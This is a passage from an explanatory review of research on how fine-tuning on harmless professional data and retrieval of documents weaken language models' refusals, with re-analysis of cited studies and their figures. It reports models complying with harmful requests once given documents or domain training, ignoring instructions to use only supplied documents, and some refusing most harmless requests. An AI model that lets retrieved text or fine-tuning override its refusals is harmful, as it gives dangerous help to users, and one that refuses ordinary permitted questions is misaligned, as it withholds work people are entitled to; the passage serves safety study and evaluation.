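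The absolute rates should be read with some caution because not every instruction is plainly harmful. One tells the robot to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine immediately. The researchers class this as unauthorised manipulation of a device, but a nurse might have good reason to say it. Instructions about devices produced some of the highest violation rates in most model families, so part of the score reflects whether a model checks the speaker's authority, which is a different skill from refusing an obvious request to hurt someone.

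Nakao and Takemoto also tried adding a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. Their average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. MedGemma 4B refused 7% of harmless instructions without the reminder and 96% with it. A hospital can't assume that a safety prompt that works on one model will leave another usable.

### Lost safety training or missing safety training?

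Developers often release the pretrained and chat versions of a model under similar names, and the maker of a medical model can start from either. If the maker starts from the pretrained version, comparing the medical model with the chat version can be badly misleading.

Suppose the pretrained version complies with 80% of harmful requests and the chat version with 10%. A developer trains the pretrained version on medical data, and the finished model complies with 60%. It looks 50 points worse than the chat version, but it is 20 points safer than its actual starting model. The researcher's comparison mixes two differences:

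specialised − chat = (specialised − pretrained) + (pretrained − chat)

In the example, this is 50 = −20 + 70. Only the −20 is an effect of the developer's training. The 70 comes from safety tuning that the specialised model never received.

A hospital faces the same 60% whether medical training removed the model's refusals or the model never had any, but the remedy differs. Gentler training might have kept existing refusals, but it won't help a model that had none, which needs them added.

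The studies differ in how well they identify the parent:

| Specialised models | Compared with | What is known about the parent |
|---|---|---|
| II-Medical | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | The same two models |
| The 14 medical models in the robot study | General-purpose counterparts | Only the family, such as Llama 3 |
| Three AdaptLLM models | "Llama-2-7B" | Descriptions conflict |

The II-Medical result is the best supported. Alibaba adds "Base" to the names of its purely pretrained Qwen3 models, so the plain name Qwen3-8B refers to the version trained to follow instructions. II-Medical's lower scores therefore represent a loss, although medical content may not be the only cause.

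The robot study is harder to interpret. If Aloe or Meditron3 started from a pretrained model, some of their higher violation rates would reflect missing safety tuning. The same doubt affects the good result for UltraMedical. If it started from pretrained Llama, its developers would have had to add enough safe behaviour of their own to beat Meta's chat model on this test, rather than preserving Meta's safety tuning.

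An older comparison by Cisco, the networking and security company, tested the AdaptLLM models, three chat models that Microsoft researchers had trained for biomedicine, finance and law. Cisco gave each of them, and a model it calls Llama-2-7B, 250 jailbreak prompts and scored the answers from 0 to 4 for harm. Llama-2-7B scored above 1 on 1.6% of the prompts, or 4 answers. The specialised models scored above 1 on 26.4%, 26.8% and 27.6%, or 66 to 69 answers each.

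Cisco has a commercial interest in this result, since its article ends by promoting its product for testing AI models. Cisco also states that the specialised models were "over 22 times more likely" to give a harmful response, but that figure is a ratio of odds (harmful answers divided by harmless ones). Harmful answers were still about 17 times as common.

How much of that difference comes from domain training depends on which model the specialised models came from. Cisco says its Llama-2-7B has strong safety guardrails, which fits the chat version but not the pretrained one. It calls the specialised models derivatives of Llama-2-7B, but also quotes their makers as training "LLaMA-7B", the name of an earlier model that Meta released without safety tuning. If the specialised models came from a pretrained model, most of the difference could be due to missing safety training. The results are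 also almost identical across medicine, finance and law, so the cause is probably something the three models share, such as the model they came from or their training method, rather than the content of any one field.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines small models from the public hub Hugging Face, nine related to Llama-3.2-1B and five to Qwen3-1.7B. Its averages for fine-tuned models also include the pretrained version and models whose makers removed the refusals on purpose. This suits the paper's aim of auditing what an organisation might download, but a bank can't use these averages to predict what training on its own loan documents would do.

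Researchers could resolve most of these doubts by testing the pretrained version, the chat version and the specialised model, instead of only two of them. The extra test would take little work and would show whether a specialised model had lost refusals, gained some or never had many. It would not separate the effect of the professional data from the effects of the developer's other changes.

### A medical fine-tune that gave worse answers

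Medical training might still reduce wrong advice, even if it does not improve refusals. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested this by comparing Qwen3-8B with a version of it fine-tuned on medical conversations and exam questions. The two models differ only in the medical training. The researchers do not identify the fine-tuned version as a public release, so the comparison is closer to a controlled experiment than to a test of a product.

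Each case comes in a clean version and a harder version that resembles the way patients talk. In one group of 40 cases, what the patient says contradicts the medical findings. For example, a patient may deny drinking when blood tests point to alcohol-related liver disease. A model "flips" when it judges the clean version correctly and the harder one incorrectly. Qwen3-8B flipped in 9 of the 33 cases whose clean version it judged correctly (27%), and the medical model built from it flipped in 14 of 28 (50%).

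Shen and colleagues conclude that medical training made the model much less stable when patients contradict the evidence. The full counts support a more modest conclusion. Some cases went the other way, with a wrong answer to the clean version and a right answer to the harder one. This happened twice for Qwen3-8B and six times for the medical version, and the flip rate leaves these cases out. Including them gives:

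| Correct judgements out of 40 | Qwen3-8B | Medical version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cases | 33 | 28 |
| Contradictory cases | 26 | 20 |

The medical version did worse on both kinds of case, but the contradictions reduced the two models' correct answers by almost the same number, seven and eight. The medical version was already five correct answers behind on the clean cases, which contradicts Shen and colleagues' statement that its scores on clean cases showed no sign of its problems. It also fell behind on clean cases in another group, where the task was to pick out the most urgent complaint, with 34 of 40 right against 38 for Qwen3-8B.

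The researchers also report that medical training made the model less fair. They wrote 40 pairs of cases with the same clinical content but a patient of a different sex, age or background. Qwen3-8B picked up noticeably different amounts of clinical information in 6 pairs, and the medical version did so in 13. But in the example they give, the symptoms are also presented differently. In one version, a 45-year-old male engineer has crushing chest pain, described in the style of a medical note. In the other, a 68-year-old female cleaner complains at length about itchy feet and mentions a tight chest in passing. A model could miss her chest symptoms because of how she describes them, regardless of her age or sex.

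The fairness significance tests compare the medical version with the larger models DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, not with Qwen3-8B. They show that the medical version is less fair than those models, but not that medical training made it less fair. One measure, the extraction of facts from emotional accounts, improved slightly after training, although both versions scored near the bottom of the scale. The study does not support the idea that medical training reduces wrong advice, but with 40 cases per test and only one fine-tuned model, it is too small to show how much harm such training does.

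## Why harmless training data can weaken refusals

The loss in ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward refusals, so we would expect some to disappear. It is harder to explain why they can disappear much faster than other abilities, and why the same data leave some models almost unchanged. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs. The model's unsafe-response rate rose from 6% to 75%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55%.

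*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) groups published explanations by whether they concern the superficiality of safety tuning, the content of the training data, or the model's parameters. Many of these explanations describe the same change at different levels, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against another.

### The opening of the answer

The first words of an answer strongly affect the rest. A model that starts with "I can't help with" almost always goes on to refuse, while one that starts with "Sure, here are the steps" usually helps. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls safety tuning shallow if it mainly changes the pretrained model's probabilities for the first few tokens. It reports that making refusal openings more likely is enough to make a model without safety tuning about as safe as one with it.

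Harmless training examples almost always begin by answering, so each one makes a direct answer slightly more likely. Suppose a model gives a refusal opening a probability of 0.55 and a compliant one 0.45. If it always picks the more likely opening, it refuses every time, but moving 0.06 of the probability from refusal to compliance makes it comply every time.

Guo and colleagues tested this by forcing fine-tuned models to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing their weights. In a Llama model that had received about 10,000 extra safety examples before the harmless training, the unsafe-response rate fell from 60% to 2%. In one that had received only 256, it fell from 86% to 35%, so the opening words strongly affect whether a model refuses but do not fully determine it. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) gives related support. Its training method preserves refusals by keeping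 the model's confidence in a small set of safety-related tokens close to that of the starting model, although those tokens need not come at the start of an answer.

We can't tell from this explanation which datasets will weaken refusals. Training on answers to exam questions often leaves a model's refusals intact, even though those answers don't begin with refusals either. "Shallow" also describes the model's behaviour better than it describes what the model has learned. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserts it partway through a harmful answer. The model's internal state at that marker differs clearly between harmful and harmless content, and the difference is clearer the later the marker appears.

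### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat such a list as a point in space and look for a direction associated with refusing. Chhabra and colleagues write out the usual method, the difference of means:

*r* = *μ* − *ν*

*μ* = average of *a*(*x*) over harmful prompts

*ν* = average of *a*(*x*) over harmless prompts

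Here *a*(*x*) is the activation for prompt *x* at a chosen layer and token position. The vector *r* points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. The researchers compute *r* for many layers and positions and keep the vector that most affects refusals.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tested that effect by changing the chat models' activations. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction stopped most of these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

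Fine-tuning could therefore weaken refusals by reducing how far harmful requests push the model in this direction. Chhabra and colleagues found that the signal along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker in a medical version of Llama-2-Chat than in the starting model, at the layer they examined. Almost none of the loss came from that layer's own weights, so earlier layers must have passed on a weaker signal. The medical model still refused direct requests but was vulnerable to jailbreaks, which fits a smaller safety margin better than a complete loss of refusals.

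*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, covering 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each starting model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the same classifiers to its fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifiers worked as well on every fine-tuned version as on its starting model, including one version that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

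The change appeared at the last token before the answer. In versions whose compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points, the separation along the refusal direction fell to a median of 43% of its original size, compared with 88% in the others. On a scale where the average harmless request is 0 and the average harmful one is 1, Llama's activation for a request about how to rob a bank fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, and the model complied. After training on school maths problems, the activation was 1.01, and the model refused. The models had generally kept the information that a request was harmful, but it influenced their answers less. That may be why Guo and colleagues could restore refusals with only ten safety examples after their 100-example training.

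Cao and colleagues don't claim that the shift causes compliance. Any training on answers changes the model's state just before it answers. Even a classifier for the length of the request lost accuracy at that point, though this loss was less closely correlated with refusals. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the separation at the end of the request also fell, to a median of 84% in the models with weakened refusals.

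Guo and colleagues copied the final-layer activation from the safety-tuned model into its fine-tuned version, which restored 97% of the preference for opening with a refusal. But that activation almost completely determines the first token, so the result is weak evidence about where the problem began.

Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them had similar effects. More importantly for a deployer, the refusal direction describes what changes inside the model but doesn't explain why a particular dataset causes that change.

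### Harmless examples that train like harmful ones

A recipe and instructions for making a weapon may both begin "Here are the steps" and continue as a numbered list. They may therefore produce similar gradients, meaning that training on either one would change the model's weights in similar ways. If so, training on enough recipes could have some of the effect of training on weapon instructions.

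*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* builds on work by He, Xia and Henderson, who looked for the Alpaca examples whose internal representations were closest to those of harmful examples. Most of the top 100 were lists, and fine-tuning on all 100 raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's unsafe-response rate from 0% to 41%. The newer study grouped Alpaca examples by similarity and took 100 from a group of list questions, without comparing them with any harmful data. Fine-tuning on these raised the rate to 56%.

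Guo and colleagues tested whether harmless training data must resemble harmful data to weaken refusals. They trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful data. Its unsafe-response rate still reached 53%, compared with 76% after training on 100 random examples. Choosing dissimilar examples therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

However, their training was unusually harsh and lowered general-knowledge scores by 14 points. This broader damage could have hidden some of the differences between examples. With LoRA, training on 100 Alpaca examples left the unsafe-response rate at only 2%, but training on 5,000 raised it to 45%.

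Maths problems also show that the effect depends on the model. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, school maths weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points but barely affected the other models. Medical exam questions did not weaken refusals substantially in any of them, while Alpaca did so in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven standard models. (The eighth has a different architecture, and its refusals weakened less.)

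Another risk in professional data may come from harmless prompts that a safety-tuned model tends to refuse. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) creates such prompts by rewriting harmless ones, pairs them with ordinary harmless answers, and studies when a model that learns to answer them also starts answering harmful requests. Hospital data may already include similar prompts, such as a toxicologist's legitimate question about a fatal dose, and a model that learns to answer them might become less cautious with other people too. This is an inference from the mechanism, not a result from hospital data.

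In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 500 legal, 476 cybersecurity or 1,131 engineering examples and tested it with three kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate rose from 18.8% to 21.7% after training on legal or cybersecurity data, and to 20.0% after training on engineering data. The reported percentages are consistent with 80 prompts per attack, so the legal increase represents only one to four extra successes per attack.

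They also looked for features of the data that might predict vulnerability, including answer length, toxicity and vocabulary variety. But they had only six datasets, and the two deliberately harmful ones had by far the highest attack success rates. That is too little evidence for a law firm to work out which of its documents are risky.

### Similarity to the original safety data

Another possibility is that fine-tuning does more damage when the new data resemble the examples that taught the model to refuse. New training would then overwrite the behaviour more easily. To test this, the *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse* researchers started from the pretrained Llama-2-7B and built their own chat models. Each model learned from the same conversations but received different safety data. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. These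 are the unsafe-response rates:

| Safety data | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 examples most like the new data | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 examples least like the new data | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000 examples most like the new data | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 examples least like the new data | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
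| All 7,700 examples | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Less similar safety data gave more durable refusals, but the differences here are only 3 to 7 points, and the largest, in a 13-billion-parameter model, was 10. The pattern also had an exception, because the smaller model was worse off after fine-tuning on Alpaca with 1,000 random safety examples than with the 1,000 most similar ones. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. Most deployers couldn't use similarity to choose a model, since they don't have the developer's safety data to compare with their own.

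### Answer format, identity statements and role-play

In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on medical questions and answers. They then repeated the training with answers that another model had rewritten as structured, itemised text with the same meaning. The table gives the rates of unsafe responses to 5,000 direct harmful questions.

| Starting model | Before | Original medical answers | Rewritten answers |
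|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 4.4% | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| Mistral | 16.0% | 41.2% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2 | 4.1% | 11.1% | 6.3% |

This seems to contradict the finding that lists are dangerous. The two results could both hold if the list format matters less than how closely an answer resembles what the model would already write. A safety-tuned Llama model did the rewriting, so it probably changed more than the layout. Fraser and colleagues likewise found that training Llama on its own answers did little harm. Li and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the rewriting model's style.

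They also found large effects from identity statements such as "as an AI", which appeared in thousands of answers in a dataset about Singaporean culture. After training on a rewritten version of that dataset, Llama-3 gave unsafe responses 3.1% of the time. Removing the identity statements raised the rate to 39.3%, and telling the model to act as a tourist guide as well raised it to 64.2%. Qwen2's rate changed by only about two percentage points across the same three versions, and the tourist-guide role made Mistral slightly safer.

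Identity statements may work because they resemble the beginning of a refusal, such as "As an AI language model, I can't", which would support the explanation based on opening tokens. The medical dataset included an instruction to act as a medical professional, but removing it lowered Llama-3's rate only from 15.3% to 13.9%. A hospital is therefore unlikely to solve the problem just by deleting the role from its training prompts.

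### The geometric account

Refusals seem to depend on relatively few of the directions in which a model's billions of weights can change. Training on an unrelated task should therefore start out almost perpendicular, or orthogonal, to those directions and leave refusals alone. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the training may not stay orthogonal.

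Let *g* be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights and *P* the projection onto the safety-sensitive directions. The matrix *F* measures how strongly the model's safe answers change when the weights move in each direction. The result needs three conditions:

1. A small number of directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity in *F*.
2. The first update barely touches those directions: ‖*Pg*‖ ≤ *ε*, where *ε* is small.
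3. The gradient turns towards them as the weights move: ‖*F*^½ *P*(∇*g*)*g*‖ ≥ *γ*, where *γ* is greater than zero.

After a short training time *t*, the change in the weights is approximately

−*t g* + (*t*²/2)(∇*g*)*g*

Condition 2 means the first term hardly affects refusals, but condition 3 means the second term does affect them. Movement in the sensitive directions therefore grows with *t*², and the damage grows with the square of that movement. The main result is that damage to safe behaviour grows at least in proportion to *t*⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply that minimum damage by 16.

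The proof covers only the early stage of training, which it assumes is smooth and continuous. The main version also assumes the starting model already gives exactly the desired safe answers, although the paper has a version with weaker assumptions. The stated bounds leave an error term of order *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small. The fourth-power law therefore holds only if that error is negligible, which the three conditions do not guarantee.

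Springer and colleagues did not directly test whether real datasets meet condition 3, because measuring *γ* required too much computation. Instead, they measured how much the finished weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this overlap separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, but with LoRA it was not clearly related to harmfulness.

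Their results also don't support the claim that damage is inevitable. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, LoRA training on 100 maths problems raised Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.63 but barely changed Llama-3.2-3B, which went from 1.11 to 1.10. The theory describes how harmless training could cause damage, but a bank can't yet use it to predict whether its own training will.

### A starting model that rarely refuses

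These explanations mainly concern models that already refuse well. The predictions below for a model that rarely refuses are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

| Explanation | Likely effect of harmless domain data | What might create refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Opening tokens | Little further loss, since most answers already begin by complying | Answers that open with a refusal |
| Refusal direction | Little further loss if the direction already has little influence | Training that strengthens its influence on answers |
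| Resemblance to harmful data | Little further loss | Nothing in the explanation; safer examples only do less damage |
| Similarity to safety data | No clear prediction if there were no safety data | Nothing in the explanation |
| Format, identity and role-play | Depends on the style of the answers | Refusals or AI identity statements in the data |
| Geometry | No clear prediction, because the model is not already giving the desired safe answers | Nothing in the explanation |

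Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model with weak refusals refuse even less often. Ministral-8B complied with 24% of harmful requests before Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it, and with 46% to 92% after they trained it on everyday instructions or code.

In the similarity experiment, fine-tuning on harmless data had mixed effects on models trained without safety data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the unsafe-response rate fell from 63% to 55% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 71% to 50% for the 13-billion-parameter model. After SAMSum, the 13-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 71% to 85%. Both models also gave lower-quality answers to ordinary questions after Alpaca, so their unsafe-response rates may have fallen because their answers got worse rather than because they refused more often.

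The most encouraging case is Mistral in Li and colleagues' study. Training on science and technology questions raised its unsafe-response rate from 16% to 47%, but training on answers rewritten by a safety-tuned model lowered it to 12%. Mistral may have picked up some of that model's behavior. Even so, 91% of jailbreaks worked.

None of the six explanations predicts that ordinary medical, legal or financial answers would teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Examples in which a bank's assistant declines to give personal investment advice might teach a model to decline similar questions, but none of these experiments tested whether it would also start refusing requests for help with fraud.

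## Controlled experiments: harmful questions with and without retrieved documents

Retrieval does not change a model's weights, so it can affect safety only through what it adds to the prompt. Researchers can test for such an effect by asking the same model the same harmful questions with and without retrieved documents and comparing the answers.

An and colleagues tested eleven chat models on 5,592 harmful questions from nine public test sets, with and without retrieved documents. The documents came from the June 2024 English Wikipedia, split into about 20 million passages of at least 1,000 characters, and the search program supplied five passages per question. The instructions were almost identical in both settings, except that they required the model to use only its own knowledge when it had no documents and only the documents when it had them. The researchers assumed that a model should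 refuse every question in both settings.

Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often when given retrieved documents. Llama-3-8B's unsafe-response rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 questions to more than 500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to about 1%. Telling the models that they could also use their own knowledge made almost no difference.

Without documents, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 risk categories, mainly legal practice, malware and financial advice. With documents, it gave unsafe answers in all 16. Some of the legal and financial answers may have been harmless replies to reasonable questions, but unsafe answers also increased for misinformation, adult content and political campaigning.

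### Where the 9.2% comes from

An and colleagues tested whether dangerous information in the retrieved Wikipedia passages could explain the unsafe responses. They had two models check the passages for harmful answers to each question, and reviewed the passages that both models flagged. For 5.3% of the questions, at least one of the five passages contained a harmful answer, most often about malware.

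Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions with safe passages and 31.5% of those with an unsafe one. Weighting the two rates by how often each case occurred gives the overall figure:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

About 82% of the unsafe answers therefore came from questions with entirely safe passages. Cleaning the document collection would have removed only a small part of the problem. The same calculation gives the last column for the other safety-tuned models:

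| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document | All questions with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
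| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |

The remaining three models, two versions of Mistral-7B and its derivative Zephyr, were less safe than all of these even without documents.

The gap between 7.9% and 31.5% may not be entirely due to the passages. Questions with unsafe passages were mostly about malware, a subject on which Llama-3-8B was already relatively weak. That doesn't explain the rise from 0.3% to 7.9%, because without documents the model refused nearly every question.

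An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. The ranking of all eleven models broadly supports this, but the conclusion is less useful for choosing among the safest ones. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored 0.3% without documents, so a bank could not have used an ordinary safety test to choose among them.

### How safe documents lead to harmful answers

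The researchers read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe passages and found two behaviours. In some answers, the model put harmless information to a harmful use. One passage described how police use GPS trackers to follow a fleeing car, and the model turned it into advice on using GPS to escape. Another explained why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, and the model used it to write a speech denying climate change.

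In other cases, the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. Models often ignore that instruction on harmless questions too. When An and colleagues supplied random passages with 445 factual questions, Phi-3-Medium still answered 29% correctly, almost certainly from its own knowledge. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly, so it seemed to follow the instruction almost perfectly, yet it became much less safe on harmful questions. A hospital that tests the instruction only with harmless questions could wrongly conclude that it works.

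Gemma-7B shows that a system can look safe because it works badly. When given documents, it had one of the lowest unsafe-response rates, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents. No other model refused more than 5%. Gemma-7B often responded that the documents contained nothing relevant when they did.

Jailbreak prompts optimised without retrieval mostly failed once the prompt contained documents. This should not reassure deployers much, because plain harmful questions worked more often with documents than without them.

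### Separating the answer from the topic

A retrieved passage can affect a model in several ways. It may contain the harmful answer, bring up a dangerous subject, or just make the prompt longer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated these possibilities by choosing the documents themselves instead of using a search program. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions from Wikipedia articles that contained usable information, and tested 346 of them, spread over 20 categories from fraud to chemical weapons. Each model answered every question in four conditions:

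- with no documents;
- with an article that contained all or part of the answer;
- with articles on the same topic that did not contain the answer;
- with random articles on harmless subjects, such as birds or gardens.

The experiment covered five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three safety judges flagged it. All five models gave harmful answers most often when the document contained the answer and least often with random documents. With on-topic documents, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B had rates roughly equal to or below their rates without documents. Phi-4-14B's rate was slightly higher than without documents, though still very low. Only Qwen-2.5-7B's rate was clearly higher.

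The researchers also measured how often an answer contained the specific information requested, whether or not the judges considered it harmful:

| Model | No documents | Answer in the document | On-topic documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
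| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

On-topic documents made Gemma much less likely to reveal the information than no documents. Qwen's likelihood of revealing it hardly changed, even though the judges found more of its answers harmful with them. The extra harmful answers therefore probably gave general help with the task more often than the exact fact requested. In one example, Qwen without documents refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. With on-topic documents, it noted that they did not contain the details, then described what the process would involve anyway. This is the second behaviour that An and colleagues saw.

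Random documents made the models safer partly because the models replied that the information was not in the documents. Without documents, Phi-4 refused a question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful, and suggested where to find support. When given gardening articles, it refused because the articles did not cover the subject. This second kind of refusal gives no protection when the documents contain the answer, as professional collections may well do. For example, a bank's manual on detecting money laundering has to describe how people launder money.

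A reply that begins by saying the documents lack the information may not be a refusal. The researchers used a model to sort the refusals by reason, and two people checked 100 of its labels. Nearly all the disagreements were over answers that the checkers did not consider refusals, such as one that apologised for having no relevant documents and then answered from general knowledge.

Each question came with one article in the answer condition and usually three in the on-topic and random conditions. The models were most harmful with only one article, so length is unlikely to explain the peak in harm. The questions exclude legal and medical advice, and the researchers ran the test once for each model.

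### Why the two experiments disagree about safe documents

An and colleagues found that safe documents made most models less safe, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found this clearly in only one of five models. The two studies tested none of the same models, which could account for much of the difference.

The two studies also asked different kinds of questions, which probably matters. An and colleagues included requests to write something, such as a speech or a guide, and a harmless article can supply plenty of material for a misleading speech. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to generate harmful content and asked questions with specific answers, which the model has to supply from its training if the article lacks them. Their test therefore gave a model less opportunity to use harmless text harmfully. Some of An and colleagues' safe passages may also have contained information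 that was useful for a harmful answer but did not amount to one.

A third experiment helps separate the effect of the model from that of the documents. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. GPT-4 rated each page from 1 (opposes the harmful act) to 5 (would help someone carry it out). The researchers gave the pages to eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

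| What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Relevant page placed in the prompt | 2.47 |
| Relevant page that the model fetched on request | 2.66 |
| Fetched page that opposed the harmful act | 2.25 |
| Fetched page on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |

Even safety warnings and counterarguments raised the average, but the models differed in the same way that Indira Saravanan and Fraser found. Of the three models that appear in both studies, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 1.97 to 2.90 with opposing pages. Gemma-3-12B went from 2.02 to 1.97 and Llama-3.1-8B from 1.76 to 1.93, but neither change was reliable.

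Four of the eight models were versions of Qwen-2.5. Opposing pages raised their scores by an average of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the other four. The effect is not limited to Qwen, since the score for IBM's Granite-3.1-8B rose by 0.40, but a different choice of models would have produced a much smaller overall average.

Nawal and colleagues also tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1, but they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.61, so commercial models still need testing.

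The three experiments support An and colleagues' central claim that a model can refuse harmful questions in an ordinary test but answer them when given documents. They also confirm that safe documents do not guarantee safe answers, though how much this matters depends on the model and probably on the type of request.

Two of their other conclusions need qualifying. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of five models without documents but the least safe when given on-topic documents or the answer, so the models' safety ranking can change. An and colleagues also concluded that longer contexts increase unsafe behaviour. That may hold for relevant passages, but random documents made every model safer even though they lengthened the prompt.

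Their warning about incompetent models that look safe still applies to Gemma-7B, but incompetence does not explain the newer results. All five of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's models could use documents well, answering 82–92% of harmless questions correctly when the documents contained the answer. The models that did best on these questions tended to give away less harmful information, though five models are too few to establish a pattern.

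### When the model does its own searching

A simple retrieval system runs a search for every question. A search agent is a model that decides whether to search, writes its own queries and can search several times. It can therefore refuse before it sees any documents, but it also has a new task to complete.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with agents built on them. The tests included 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a set designed to detect excessive refusals, and 250 harmful tasks from SafeArena, a test for web agents. The table shows refusal rates for the plain models, the Wikipedia agents and one of two kinds of web-search agent.

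| Model | XSTest: plain | Wikipedia | Web | SafeArena: plain | Wikipedia | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 90% | 62% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 82% | 65% | 62% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 88% | 63% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 95% | 81% | 79% | 86% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | 75% | 68% | 57% |

Refusals fell in all 20 comparisons, but many of the answers that replaced them did little harm. With Wikipedia retrieval, Llama's refusal rate on XSTest fell by 12 points, but its safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 5.

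This weakens the paper's claim that agents built on safety-tuned models often behave less safely than plain models with their refusals deliberately removed. Several of the social bias results fit that claim. But on the two tests of harmful requests, only the two web agents built on Mistral and one agent built on Llama scored below the plain version without refusals. They did so only on SafeArena, by less than 0.1.

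Yu and colleagues had that Llama agent search by meaning, as many companies' systems do, instead of by keyword. Its refusal rate on SafeArena still fell from 82% to 36%, so the problem is not limited to the keyword search An and colleagues used. Refusal rates fell less for larger models. On the same test, Wikipedia access lowered the rate from 82% to 24% for the smallest Gemma 3 model and from 91% to 70% for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

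Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, compared a search agent with simple retrieval, using the same models and Wikipedia collection for both. These are the unsafe-response rates on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful instructions:

| Model | No retrieval | Documents always added | Model decides whether to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
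| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

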